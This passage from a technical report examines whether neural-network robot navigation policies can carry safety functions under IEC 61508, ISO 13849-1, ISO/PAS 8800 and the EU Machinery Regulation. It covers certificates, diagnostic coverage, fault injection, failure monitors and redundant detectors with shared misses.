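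The maker's best reply is to design a safety function that is reliable enough for any demand rate. The protective stop in the earlier warehouse example had 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 346 years of continuous operation. Most of these failures would harm nobody if the navigation program were careful, but the worst possible policy would drive at someone the moment the stop failed. Even with that policy, failures of the stop would lead to at most one collision in 346 years on average. A maker who accepts this worst case in the risk assessment need not assume anything about the policy's behavior.

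This argument holds only if the stop works at every speed and in every situation the policy can bring about, so the robot also needs a certified speed limit. The argument depends on the channel structure too. In a single-channel Category 2 system, ISO 13849-1 normally requires at least 100 tests for every demand. If a policy causes ten times as many stops as the designer expected, the tests may no longer be frequent enough.

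Level D also requires separation. TR 5469 mentions a hypervisor, which keeps programs on the same computer apart, but a separate computer is a simpler way to do this. A policy that chooses the scanner's protective field is at level A1 instead.

### The next documents for robots and cars

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the planned successor to TR 5469. It is a technical specification, so unlike TR 5469 it can contain requirements. The series has three parts:

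- Part 1 contains the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, developers are to use it together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their product.
- Part 2 gives guidance, as BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* sets out.
- Part 3 gives examples of application.

The series keeps the three uses of AI from TR 5469. According to BSI, a joint working group of the international committees for AI and for functional safety is developing it, which should make it easier to use alongside IEC 61508. Part 3 was still a committee draft in spring 2026 and could still change considerably. Its comment period closed on 11 April, according to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

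The draft third edition of IEC 61508 refers developers of class II software to this series. If that edition is published before the series, those developers will have to wait for the final text of the document they need.

Road vehicles already have a counterpart, ISO/PAS 8800, which adds AI-specific requirements to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. It complements ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by insufficient ability rather than faults. TÜV Rheinland (2026) explains that the standard covers more than software because data sets, training processes and behaviour in operation can also affect an AI system's safety. Developers must collect evidence on each and continue to monitor the system after release.

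A robot maker cannot use ISO/PAS 8800 to show that a warehouse robot meets machinery requirements, but the document's approach to evidence is still a useful model, particularly for a maker that often retrains its networks. New training images can change a robot's behaviour as much as a new program can, and under ISO/PAS 8800 both belong in the safety file.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027. Klüver and colleagues note that it explicitly counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component. A company that sells a person-detection network for use in protective stops may therefore be selling a safety component, even if it sells no hardware.

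Makers may assess the conformity of most machinery themselves, but Annex I, Part A of the Regulation lists products that must have an outside assessment. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machinery with such systems built in, although the outside assessment then covers only those systems. A notified body, a testing organisation designated by a member state, must either examine the design, verify the individual unit, or approve and monitor the maker's full quality system. This requirement applies even if the maker follows a harmonised standard.

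The Regulation also says that control systems with self-evolving behaviour or logic that operate with some autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This requirement can matter for a navigation policy even when the policy is outside the safety function. A certified speed limit and a certified boundary around the working area would meet it more convincingly than a policy trained to stay inside that area.

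### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

VLN policies are usually frozen, meaning their parameters do not change after training. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the term can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, a system's behaviour evolves only if the system keeps learning in use. A frozen network would not meet that condition, because it applies the same calculation to every image until somebody installs a new version. The drafting history gives this reading some support. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed software with safety functions, including AI systems, and lawmakers replaced that with the narrower wording about self-evolving behaviour.

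The broad reading counts training itself as the evolution, because nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, and the phrase "using machine learning approaches" describes how the behaviour arises rather than when. The practical reasons for an outside assessment also apply to frozen networks, which depend on their training data as much as networks that keep learning do, and are just as hard to inspect.

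The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, because a component that never changes in use does not evolve by itself. But it would exempt almost every network that a careful maker would consider using from compulsory assessment. TR 5469 does not support continued learning inside a safety function at all, so the assessment would mainly cover products that this guidance already rules out.

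Regular updates make it harder to decide whether a network is self-evolving, because its parameters may be frozen between updates but change every month. TR 5469 distinguishes an individual robot that adjusts its own parameters from one that receives regular updates managed by a company. On the narrow reading, only the first would clearly count as self-evolving.

A maker who takes the narrow reading still has to show that the safety function works, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers little help with that. If the reading is wrong, the maker will also have sold a product without a compulsory assessment. Using a notified body is therefore likely to be the safer choice for a first product.

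As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws, including machinery law, and must undergo an outside assessment. The answer to the frozen-network question can therefore also determine whether the Act's high-risk duties apply. Klüver and colleagues derive several requirements from these duties, including robustness, good test data and results that users can interpret. The Act also defines safety components more broadly than functional safety engineers do, because it includes parts whose failure endangers people. The Commission proposed changes to the high-risk rules in November 2025, so makers should check the current text.

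### Certificates so far

The most relevant certificate is for NeuraSafe, an AI-based camera sensor from the Czech company Invanta. The sensor watches a zone around a machine, such as a press or a robot cell, and stops the machine or prevents it from starting when a person enters. Invanta announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (April 2025) that the sensor had been certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. The company describes it as the first certified camera sensor of its kind, but does not name the certifier.

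SIL 1 is the only level at which the 2010 edition does not advise against AI, even on the broad reading. SIL 1 allows a dangerous failure rate up to ten times the SIL 2 limit, which is too high for a protective stop at PL d. Invanta was working on higher levels in 2025. In its announcement, Invanta suggests a cheaper sensor, NeuraSmart, as a complementary system for jobs such as controlling the routes of automated vehicles, so the certified product is not the one it offers for robot navigation.

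TÜV Rheinland announced its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate on 27 August 2026. The certificate covers the processes that the product development and research centre of the Chinese car maker Dongfeng uses to manage its work. It shows that an auditor can apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a real organisation, but it does not establish that any particular Dongfeng network detects pedestrians reliably.

Tally, a Simbe Robotics robot that drives through shops and scans the shelves, has a product certificate under UL 3300, a standard for service robots that operate around people. Van der Hoeven reports in *UL Solutions Grants First Certification for a Retailrobot Operating in Public Spaces* that testers examined the robot and its charging dock, with tests covering fire risk, electric shock and safe driving among people who move unpredictably. Tally uses computer vision to read price labels and find missing products,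 but mistakes in these tasks affect stocking and don't injure anyone. The article gives no SIL or PL for Tally's navigation, so the certificate is evidence about the whole robot rather than about a learned safety function.

The MR-1, an industrial robot arm from Mantis Robotics, comes closer to the level that robots usually need. Werner's *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* reports that it can move at up to 10 m/s without a fence, and that it adjusts its speed according to its measured distance from nearby objects. The testing company SGS Fimko certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and all 47 of its safety functions have PL d.

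The article attributes the MR-1's object detection to range-based sensing and does not describe any of the 47 functions as learned, so Mantis's advertising of "Physical AI" does not show that a neural network has reached PL d. If a robot uses AI for motion planning and conventional logic for its safety functions, the certificate covers only the conventional logic. A buyer can find out whether a network is part of the certified system by asking for a list of the safety functions and the components that perform each one.

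Nvidia, whose processors run many learned controllers, is trying to make certification easier for other companies. *Halos signals Nvidia's bid to make safety certification the robotics gateway* (Liang, 2026) describes its Halos programme, which transfers the safety architecture of autonomous driving to robots. The head of Nvidia's robotics business put the engineering effort at 18,600 person-years. Such a platform could supply certified hardware and supporting software, which would fall into class I under TR 5469. A robot maker would still need separate evidence for any model that runs on the platform.

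None of these cases demonstrates a learned component carrying a safety function at SIL 2 or PL d.

### Can assessors evaluate a network at all?

Omron, a Japanese maker of robots and safety equipment, argues that AI cannot manage the functional safety parts of a robot system. In *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, two of its engineers, one of them a member of ISO and IEC committees on robot safety, give two reasons.

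One problem is that nobody can reliably tell a working AI system from a faulty one. Engineers often check redundant channels by giving them the same input and treating any difference in output as a sign of a fault. This check fails if an AI system can produce different outputs from the same input when nothing is wrong. Faults in the inner layers of a network are also hard to detect from its final output.

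This objection is weaker for frozen networks than Omron suggests. Some policies choose their next action partly at random, but developers can switch off this randomness. With fixed parameters, identical hardware and a fixed order of calculation, two copies will produce the same output from the same input. Comparing their outputs can then reveal a hardware fault in one copy, but not a mistake that both make because they had the same training.

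Omron's other reason concerns failure rates. Functional safety calculations assume that hardware fails at a constant rate during its useful life, but a network's error rate depends on how closely its inputs resemble the training data. A detector that misses one person in 10,000 in a bright hall may miss far more in a dusty one, so a measured error rate applies only to the conditions in which it was measured.

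Omron is right about this, but the same is true of conventional software. The standards accept conventional software because its developers followed a controlled process and checked each part against a specification. Whether the standards can accept a network therefore depends on whether it can have a specification precise enough to check it against.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, takes a more open position in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). The guidance accepts that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those in conventional standards, and concludes that makers must close the gap with alternative safety arguments. It organises these arguments under ten headings, including data, security, human factors and maintenance. It also says that there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice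 in AI, and that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

Klüver and colleagues try to make the added measures concrete. They compiled a list of requirements, such as deterministic behaviour, redundancy, good test data and explainable results, and had experts set how fully a system must meet each one at each SIL. A developer enters how fully a new system meets each requirement. A small two-layer neural network then compares these values with the experts' values and outputs the SIL the system could achieve, along with the requirements that most influenced the result.

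The tool is useful for finding gaps early, but its reference profiles come from literature, experience and discussion, not from records of how often systems with a given profile failed. A result of SIL 2 therefore means that the system resembles what these experts would expect at SIL 2, and an assessor would still need evidence that the function works.

Klüver and colleagues also hold that black-box models, including most neural networks, are unsuitable for safety-critical systems unless developers add a component that makes them interpretable. That would be difficult for a VLN policy with billions of parameters. Their own network is far simpler, and experts can trace each of its parameters to a value they entered. The group has tested it on a mine hoist as an additional monitor alongside a conventional two-channel control system.

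The case for "can, with added measures" is therefore strongest for a network with one narrow task. Engineers can specify and test a requirement such as "detect any person in this zone within 100 milliseconds", and Invanta's certificate suggests that an assessor will accept this kind of evidence at SIL 1. For a VLN policy as the safety function, Omron's conclusion is correct for now, mainly because nobody has written a specification for an assessor to check the policy against.

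Both camps accept a network outside the safety function. Omron recommends AI for improving production in systems that are not safety-related. Klüver and colleagues describe a common solution in which a deterministic monitor without AI supervises the AI component and takes over its safety requirements.

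## Can diagnostic coverage be calculated for a learned controller?

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is a ratio of two rates, according to SICK's *Diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry from the German sensor maker:

DC = λDD / λD

λD is the rate of all dangerous failures per hour, and λDD is the rate of those that the machine's built-in tests detect. The rest, λD × (1 − DC), stays hidden until someone needs the safety function or an engineer inspects it.

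ISO 13849-1 divides diagnostic coverage into four bands: none (below 60%), low (60% to below 90%), medium (90% to below 99%) and high (99% or more). For a processor with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or an average of one such failure every 114 years, the table shows what would go undetected at the bottom of each band.

| DC | Band | Undetected dangerous failures per hour | One undetected failure every |
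|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Low | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 285 years |
| 90% | Medium | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| 99% | High | 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

Detecting a fault helps only if the machine reaches its safe state before the fault can hurt anyone. The parts that run the tests can also fail. Analog Devices notes that ISO 13849 assumes their dangerous failure rate is no more than half that of the function they check.

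The IEC 61508 definition of diagnostic coverage, as reproduced in Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, refers only to dangerous hardware failures. ISO 13849-1 likewise covers diagnostic coverage and systematic failures in separate clauses. For a learned controller, it therefore matters whether a dangerous output comes from the processor computing the network wrongly or from a network that was computed correctly.

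### Faults in the processor

A processor stores a network's parameters and intermediate results as ones and zeros. A particle strike or a low supply voltage can flip one of them. In an eight-bit number, flipping the lowest bit turns 5 into 4, while flipping the highest turns it into 133. These are random failures with rates that engineers can estimate, so the DC calculation carries over:

1. Engineers list the places in the chip where a fault can occur and estimate a rate for each.
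2. They inject faults into a simulation of the chip while it runs the network.
3. They count the faults that cause a dangerous output and note which of those the chip's tests detect.
4. They weight each fault by its rate and divide the detected total by the overall total.

Injecting every possible fault into a complex car chip is impractical, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), so engineers need to choose a sample. In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network accelerator meant for satellites by injecting 100,000 randomly chosen faults per test, one at a time, while the chip computed a single network layer. In the unprotected chip, 6.5 to 7.6% of the faults put a wrong result into memory, and most of the others had no effect.

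The protected version splits the accelerator into two halves that run the same calculation at slightly different times. If their results differ, the chip repeats the step. Error-correcting codes protect the connection to memory, and three copies of the control logic vote on each output. With these protections, 0.20 to 0.25% of faults led to a wrong result, a reduction of about 96%.

If every wrong result were dangerous and every fault equally likely, that would correspond to medium coverage. A claim of diagnostic coverage would need a measured rate for each type of fault, including permanent damage, which this test did not include. The protection adds 15% to the chip's area and cuts its throughput by 48%. A similar slowdown would increase MemVLN's time per decision from 0.69 seconds to about 1.3 seconds, so a robot maker might prefer to buy a second processor.

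The tests on the unprotected chip also show why a simple watchdog timer, which reacts when a processor stops responding, isn't enough. The chip seldom froze when Tedeschi and colleagues flipped bits in its control logic. More often, it skipped part of the calculation and carried on with a wrong answer, for instance because a corrupted counter ended a loop early.

How much a flipped bit matters depends on the network. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected errors into JARVIS-1, an agent that plays Minecraft. A large language model plans its subtasks, and a smaller network chooses each movement. Success collapsed when about two in 100 million bits in the planner's calculations were wrong. With errors in the movement network, success didn't collapse until about one in 10,000 bits was wrong, a rate 5,000 times higher.

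Xie and colleagues give two reasons why the planner tolerates errors less well than the movement network. First, a bad plan misdirects many later movements, whereas the next decision can correct a bad movement. Second, large language models produce a few unusually large internal values, and an error in one of these distorts the scaling of all the others. A vision-language navigation (VLN) policy has a language model at its core, so it shares the planner's weakness, but it makes a new decision every step or few steps, which gives it some of the movement network's ability to recover. Its error tolerance would need a separate test.

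The timing of an error mattered too. Errors did little harm while the agent was looking for trees but often ruined the task while it was chopping one down. Similarly, a robot's wrong turn is harmless in an empty hall but dangerous beside a person. An assessor can avoid predicting the situation by treating every wrong result as dangerous.

Xie and colleagues also built a low-overhead detector into the circuit. It checks whether each result lies within the range seen in normal operation and sets anything outside it to zero. Smaller errors that stay within the range go undetected, and some of them still damage the planner's output. They designed the check so that the chip could run at a lower voltage and save energy, so they do not report a figure for diagnostic coverage.

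Most VLN policies run on graphics processors, where the usual test of flipping a single bit may be too simple. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million simulator hours of fault injection on a production-class graphics processor. Some faults produced infinities, zeros or not-a-number (NaN) values. Faults that flipped bits usually flipped more than one. If engineers check a diagnostic only against single-bit flips, its coverage in service may therefore be lower than they calculated.

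All these difficulties have known remedies, and a robot maker can obtain a defensible DC figure for the processor. But even 99% coverage would mean only that the chip almost always either computes the network correctly or reports that it has not.

### Wrong outputs from healthy hardware

A hardware test cannot detect a policy that treats a glass door as an open passage, because the hardware is not at fault. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) similarly attributes random changes in a neuron's connections while a car is operating to a conventional fault in the system running the network, but classes a poor training set as a fault specific to machine learning.

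*VEDLIoT* (2022) disputes the assumption that software has only systematic faults, on the grounds that deep learning is probabilistic. For a frozen network, this puts the randomness in the wrong place, since chance enters only through the images the robot happens to meet. One can still write down a failure rate for a particular robot in a particular building:

λ = Σ rₖ × pₖ

Here rₖ is how often situation k occurs per hour, and pₖ is the probability that the policy does something dangerous in it. If a monitor detects a share dₖ of those failures, its overall coverage is Σ rₖpₖdₖ / Σ rₖpₖ.

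Suppose a robot passes 10 glass doors an hour and misjudges one in 1,000, and the monitor catches 10% of these mistakes. It also meets one dust cloud an hour and makes a dangerous mistake 5% of the time, and the monitor catches 95% of those mistakes. Coverage is then about 81%. In a building where it passes 50 glass doors an hour, the same robot and monitor have a coverage of about 53%, which falls in the "none" category of ISO 13849-1. But nobody has a complete list of situations, so neither the total rate of dangerous mistakes nor the detected rate is known.

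A monitor would also need extremely high coverage. To bring the 72 contacts an hour calculated earlier below the PL d limit, it could miss no more than one contact in 72 million. Even if only one contact in 1,000 were dangerous, it could miss no more than one dangerous contact in 72,000.

### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain outputs

An out-of-distribution detector calculates how far an input lies from the training data and raises an alarm when the distance passes a threshold. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues tested four such detectors on a small network that estimates an electric motor's rotor angle from currents and voltages (*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, 2025). They disturbed these inputs with noise, offsets, delays and dropouts. A good detector would raise the alarm when a disturbance pushed the angle error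 beyond 3 degrees, and only then.

None of the four did this for every disturbance. One distance measure worked best for noise and changes in signal strength, another for delays, and a histogram method for constant offsets, but all fell short of the requirements in these tests. This is discouraging because the conditions were favourable. The network had only a few inputs, and Scholz and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each type of disturbance, which for a robot in service would require knowing what will go wrong next. They recommend combining such detectors with other checks on the whole system.

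Another, more basic problem is that an unfamiliar image, such as a warehouse with new posters, may be harmless, while the policy may make a dangerous mistake in a familiar corridor.

Uncertainty estimates use the network's output instead. Some measure how evenly a network spreads its probability over the possible answers. Others compare several separately trained networks and treat disagreement as a warning, although networks with similar training may make the same mistake. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence with correctness for three models that judged scenes from robot recordings. Qwen was somewhat more confident when it was right, with a correlation of 0.29 to 0.35 when given only images. InternVL tended to be more confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of about −0.5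 for the longest image histories. A confidence threshold that improves one model's results can therefore worsen another's.

### Failure predictors for robot policies

A more direct approach is to train a second network to recognise when a robot is about to fail. Most recent work concerns vision-language-action policies, the counterparts of VLN policies that typically control robot arms. The designs differ mainly in what they observe:

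- *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether successive action plans agree with each other. A vision-language model also watches a video of the robot and judges whether the task is progressing.
- Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, combine a detector for the current image with a predictor that estimates the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.
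- *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on detectors that read the policy's internal signals, and trains with altered scenes so that the detector still works when conditions change.

These systems raise an alarm when a failure score reaches a threshold. Many set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores from earlier runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the highest score from 19 successful runs as its threshold. A twentieth successful run under the same conditions has a one-in-20 chance of scoring highest, so the expected false alarm rate is at most 5% of successful runs. For a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day, that could still mean five unnecessary stops.

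The method limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures, which DC depends on. *FailureSpot* (2026) also calibrates on successful runs, with a threshold that varies during the task. Successful runs of VLN policies often include contact, as VLN-SAFE showed, so a threshold calibrated on them could treat many collisions as normal. A developer would have to calibrate on contact-free runs instead.

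Detection rates also depend on what counts as a detection. The surgical test counts any alarm after the failure begins, however late, and reports the delay separately. *FailureSpot* scores each moment of a run and compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began. This is more useful for a mobile robot that needs time to brake.

Few of these tests contain enough failures to support a high detection rate. The surgical test used 20 failed runs for each type of failure in simulation and 10 on the real robot. If a monitor catches all of n independent failures, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/n). That bound is 86% for 20 failures and only 74% for 10.

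### Vision-language models as monitors

General-purpose vision-language models could save developers the work of training a separate detector. Farooq and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, on 25 recordings from mobile robots. The models received 2 to 32 successive images, in some tests with speed and laser data, and had to classify each situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe.

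The best accuracy was 73.4%. A program that always answered "safe" would have scored 71.6%, because that share of the 34,912 frames was safe. None of the 96 configurations recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames.

The models were better at warning in advance. Farooq and colleagues treated "potentially unsafe" as an alarm and examined 86 unsafe events. An alarm counted as useful if it left the robot enough time to react and brake, but came no more than a set interval before the last moment at which the robot could still do so. The table uses the longest interval, 5 seconds, and shows the two image-only InternVL configurations with the most useful alarms and the highest coverage of events.

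| InternVL configuration | Useful | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |

With six images, InternVL gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, or 97.7%. This figure overstates coverage, because in 15 of those 84 cases the robot could not have stopped in time. An early alarm might still prevent harm if the robot stops for it. However, a monitor that raised the alarm constantly would also warn before every event. This configuration labelled only 54% of frames correctly, so frequent alarms may explain much of its high event coverage.

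The models were small and had not been trained for the task, so larger or specially trained ones may do better. But for one of the three robots, a few lines of conventional code could get every label right, because the correct labels came from a threshold on the distance measured by its front laser.

### What predicts a collision in VLN-SAFE

VLN-SAFE also allows a direct comparison of warning signals. In the runs with sliding switched off, Pham and colleagues recorded several possible signals at each decision and checked whether the robot collided within its next three movements.

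They compared the signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen decision that leads to a collision has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the signal tends to give higher scores to decisions that don't lead to a collision.

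The policy's own scores include how evenly it spreads probability across actions, the gap between its top two actions, and the probability it assigns to stopping. The depth signal is the predicted distance between the robot's body and the nearest visible surface after the next step. The movement-history signal flags a forward step if the robot has already been blocked at almost the same position and heading. The results for the standard R2R-CE routes are below.

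| Policy | AUROC, policy's scores | AUROC, depth | AUROC, history | Collided steps flagged by history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 0.416–0.673 | 0.811 | 0.891 | 85.3% |
| ETPNav | 0.492–0.564 | 0.759 | 0.916 | 91.1% |
| OmniNav | 0.493 | 0.826 | 0.862 | 82.3% |
| StreamVLN | 0.358–0.539 | 0.832 | 0.981 | 98.6% |
| CMA | 0.301–0.523 | 0.826 | 0.974 | 99.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 0.412–0.415 | 0.779 | 0.931 | 99.1% |

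The policies' scores predict collisions poorly. Inverting CMA's worst signal would raise it from 0.301 to 0.699, but the right direction differs between policies, so each would need its own calibration, and depth would still do better. The policies' internal signals may contain more information about collisions than their scores do, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

Switching to the policies' next-best option would also rarely prevent a collision. Only 0.4 to 4.0% of risky decisions had a safe alternative that scored within 10 points of the chosen option.

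Movement history did much better, flagging 82.3 to 99.3% of the steps that collided. All but one of the steps it flagged did collide. These percentages are not diagnostic coverage, although someone could easily mistake them for medium or high coverage.

But history can only flag a step after an earlier one has failed at the same place. If a policy drives into a cabinet 100 times in a row, history misses the first collision and flags the other 99, for a score of 99%. A policy that hits the cabinet once and turns away scores 0%, although it is clearly safer. If the obstacle is a person, the safety function needs to prevent the first collision.

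The benchmark's own counts show the same effect. Without sliding, ETP-R1 averaged 18.1 collided steps per episode, grouped into 2.6 unbroken runs. If history missed the first step of each run and caught the rest, it would flag 86% of collided steps, close to the measured 85.3%. The measured figure mostly reflects how long the policy keeps colliding once it starts.

Pham and colleagues also used the history signal to veto forward steps. With this veto alone, the robot got unstuck more often, but ETP-R1 reached the goal without any contact in 29.1% of episodes, the same as with no veto.

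Depth can signal a collision before the first contact. At places where the robot had not yet been blocked, depth still had an AUROC of 0.714 to 0.851, compared with 0.478 to 0.645 for the policies' scores. However, depth misses some boundaries that have no visible surface. AUROC is also not a detection rate, so a developer still has to choose a threshold and count the missed collisions and false alarms at that threshold.

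### What evidence would earn credit

An assessor would first need a definition of the dangerous event and of the latest time at which an alarm is still useful. The 600 kg warehouse robot needs 1.2 m to stop, so an alarm that starts the stop when a person is 0.8 m ahead counts as a miss, even if the monitor correctly predicted the collision.

The test must then contain enough independent dangerous situations. With no misses, 29 are enough to support a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence, and 299 for at least 99%. A single miss raises the 299 to 473. Thousands of frames from one collision count as one situation, and so do repeated pushes against one cabinet. The sample must also match the mix of situations at the site, because a different mix can change the result considerably, as the glass-door example shows.

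False alarms need a limit too, because staff may switch off a monitor that keeps stopping the robot. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore scores a monitor on how much it improves safety and how much it reduces availability. *RESCUE* (2026) tests monitors together with the actions they trigger. It restores earlier states of the robot and its policy and measures whether a given intervention can still recover from them. The corresponding test for a safety monitor is whether the robot avoids the person after the alarm.

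The monitor must also be independent of the policy. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes this requirement from IEC 61508-2 and has engineers look for any single cause that could disable both, such as a shared camera or power supply. The monitor must then meet the safety integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed. If the monitor were also a neural network, engineers would again have to prove that a network is reliable.

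Such evidence holds only for the tested conditions, so *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a monitor that triggers a fallback when the surroundings leave the tested range. The developer would also have to repeat the tests after retraining the policy.

With all this evidence, an assessor could accept a detection rate for a stated robot, site and policy version. To calculate a PFH from that rate, the assessor would also need to know how often the policy creates dangerous situations. The assessor could instead assume the worst possible policy, as for the protective stop. A 90% detection rate would then be far too low, and the monitor would have to meet PL d as a safety function in its own right.

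## Do redundant sensors make a learned controller tolerant of faults?

A safety function at PL d commonly has two channels, so that one broken part cannot disable it. Some robots that follow spoken or written instructions carry several cameras, but the extra cameras can rarely count as the second channel, because all the images usually go into one neural network.

### The single-fault rule

The warehouse robot's protective stop used Category 3, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. Lundteigen (2026) describes the general two-channel structure in *Machine Safety*. Each channel has an input device such as a sensor, a logic unit such as a processor, and an output device such as a switch that cuts power to the motor. Either channel can stop the machine on its own. Each logic unit monitors its own output device, and the two logic units check each other.

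If the contacts of one switch weld shut, the monitoring should reveal this before a second fault disables the other channel too.

The IEC 61508 term for this idea is hardware fault tolerance, the number of hardware faults a function can survive. The table combines Lundteigen's figures for the five categories.

| Category | Structure | Hardware fault tolerance | Diagnostic coverage | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
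| B | One channel | 0 | None | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | 0 | None | c |
| 2 | One channel with regular tests | 0 | Low to medium | d |
| 3 | Two channels | 1 | Low to medium | d |
| 4 | Two channels, with protection against accumulated faults | 1 | High | e |

Duplicating one part of a channel does not create a second channel. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a door switch stops a circular saw through a contactor, a heavy-duty relay. Adding a second contactor behind the same door switch gives a structure that fits none of the five categories. If the door switch fails, the blade keeps turning even with two contactors.

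### Common cause failure

Two complete channels can still fail together. Keyence's *PL Parameters* defines a common cause failure as the failure of different items through a single event, where neither failure causes the other. For example, an overvoltage in the power supply can disable both standard industrial controllers in a two-channel system, even if they have different designs, according to IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' research institute.

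From Category 2 upwards, ISO 13849-1 requires designers to score their measures against such events and reach at least 65 points. Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines* list some of the measures:

- Physical separation of the signal paths earns 15 points.
- Diversity earns 20. One channel might be programmable and the other hardwired, or the parts might come from different manufacturers.
- Protection against overvoltage, overpressure and similar stresses earns 15.

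Together these give 50 points, so the designer needs another 15 from the rest of the list. Because the full list adds up to 100, two identical channels can pass without any points for diversity.

That is a reasonable guide for relays but a poor one for learned detectors. The score mainly concerns events that damage or disturb hardware, so two processors with separate wiring and power supplies could score well while running copies of the same network, which could both miss the same person.

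### Extra cameras and copied networks

A robot with four cameras and one network has several input devices but a single logic unit. If the processor fails or the network misreads the scene, none of the cameras can compensate. Losing one camera can also make the network misinterpret images from the other three, because its input no longer resembles its training data. Developers can reduce this effect by training the network with some images missing, but the controller still has only one channel.

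Some recent navigation systems have only one camera. In *NavHarness*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, using colour images from a forward-facing camera. The robot succeeded in 83.3% of 24 trials. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can miss obstacles outside the camera's view and move unsafely as a result, a weakness that has also caused collisions in tests of other robots.

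After each step, NavHarness's Verify Agent checks from the pictures whether the robot has achieved its current goal, such as passing through a doorway. This helps the robot recover from wrong turns, but it isn't a second safety channel, because it depends on the same camera and checks progress along the route rather than distance from obstacles. Shi and colleagues plan to try depth sensing or panoramic pictures, which would reduce the unseen area.

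A manufacturer could run a second copy of the network with its own processor and cameras, but this would help only against hardware faults, because both copies would have learned the same mistakes.

Separately trained networks are less alike, but they are hard to compare when they output movements. Two sound policies may pass a pillar on different sides, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean that one is faulty, and averaging their commands could steer the robot into the pillar. Comparison works much better for questions with one correct answer, such as whether a person is inside a given zone, so published work on redundancy concentrates on detection.

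### How shared misses change the result

Consider two detectors that each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters. The robot stops if either detects someone, so it fails only if both miss. If their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is one encounter in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each detector's misses are shared, perhaps because dark clothing in a dim aisle defeats both. The other 95% remain independent:

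0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

The detectors now both miss about one person in 19,600, 51 times as many as before. The table gives the results for other shares and for a third detector with the same weakness.

| Share of misses in common | Two detectors miss one person in | Three detectors miss one person in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 91,000 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 19,600 | 20,000 |
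| 20% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Adding a third detector cuts the combined miss rate a thousandfold if the detectors miss independently, but only by about 2% if they share 5% of their misses. In the second case, a developer would gain far more from improving the detection of dark clothing than from adding another detector.

These rates are per encounter, whereas performance levels are defined in failures per hour. If the detectors shared 5% of their misses, a robot that meets ten people an hour would fail to detect someone about once every 82 days of continuous operation. Even with independent detectors, this would happen about once every 11 years, ten times as often as the PL d ceiling allows.

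Engineers can test for shared misses by running both detectors on the same encounters. In 100,000 encounters, independent detectors would produce 0.1 joint misses on average, while detectors that share 5% of their misses would produce about five. Such a test could reveal the overlap, but it would be far too small to confirm a joint miss rate of one in a million.

### A train detector with six channels

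*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) shows how much a design can gain if its channels are independent. The detector, for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h, has three modules. Each module has two channels with their own cameras, processor boards and power supplies. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing.

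Within a module, a voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. A second voter brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Each channel misses 4% of obstacles. This is an assumed value, chosen because published reports suggested that neither type of channel could get below 2%.
2. Both channels of a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04², or 0.16%.
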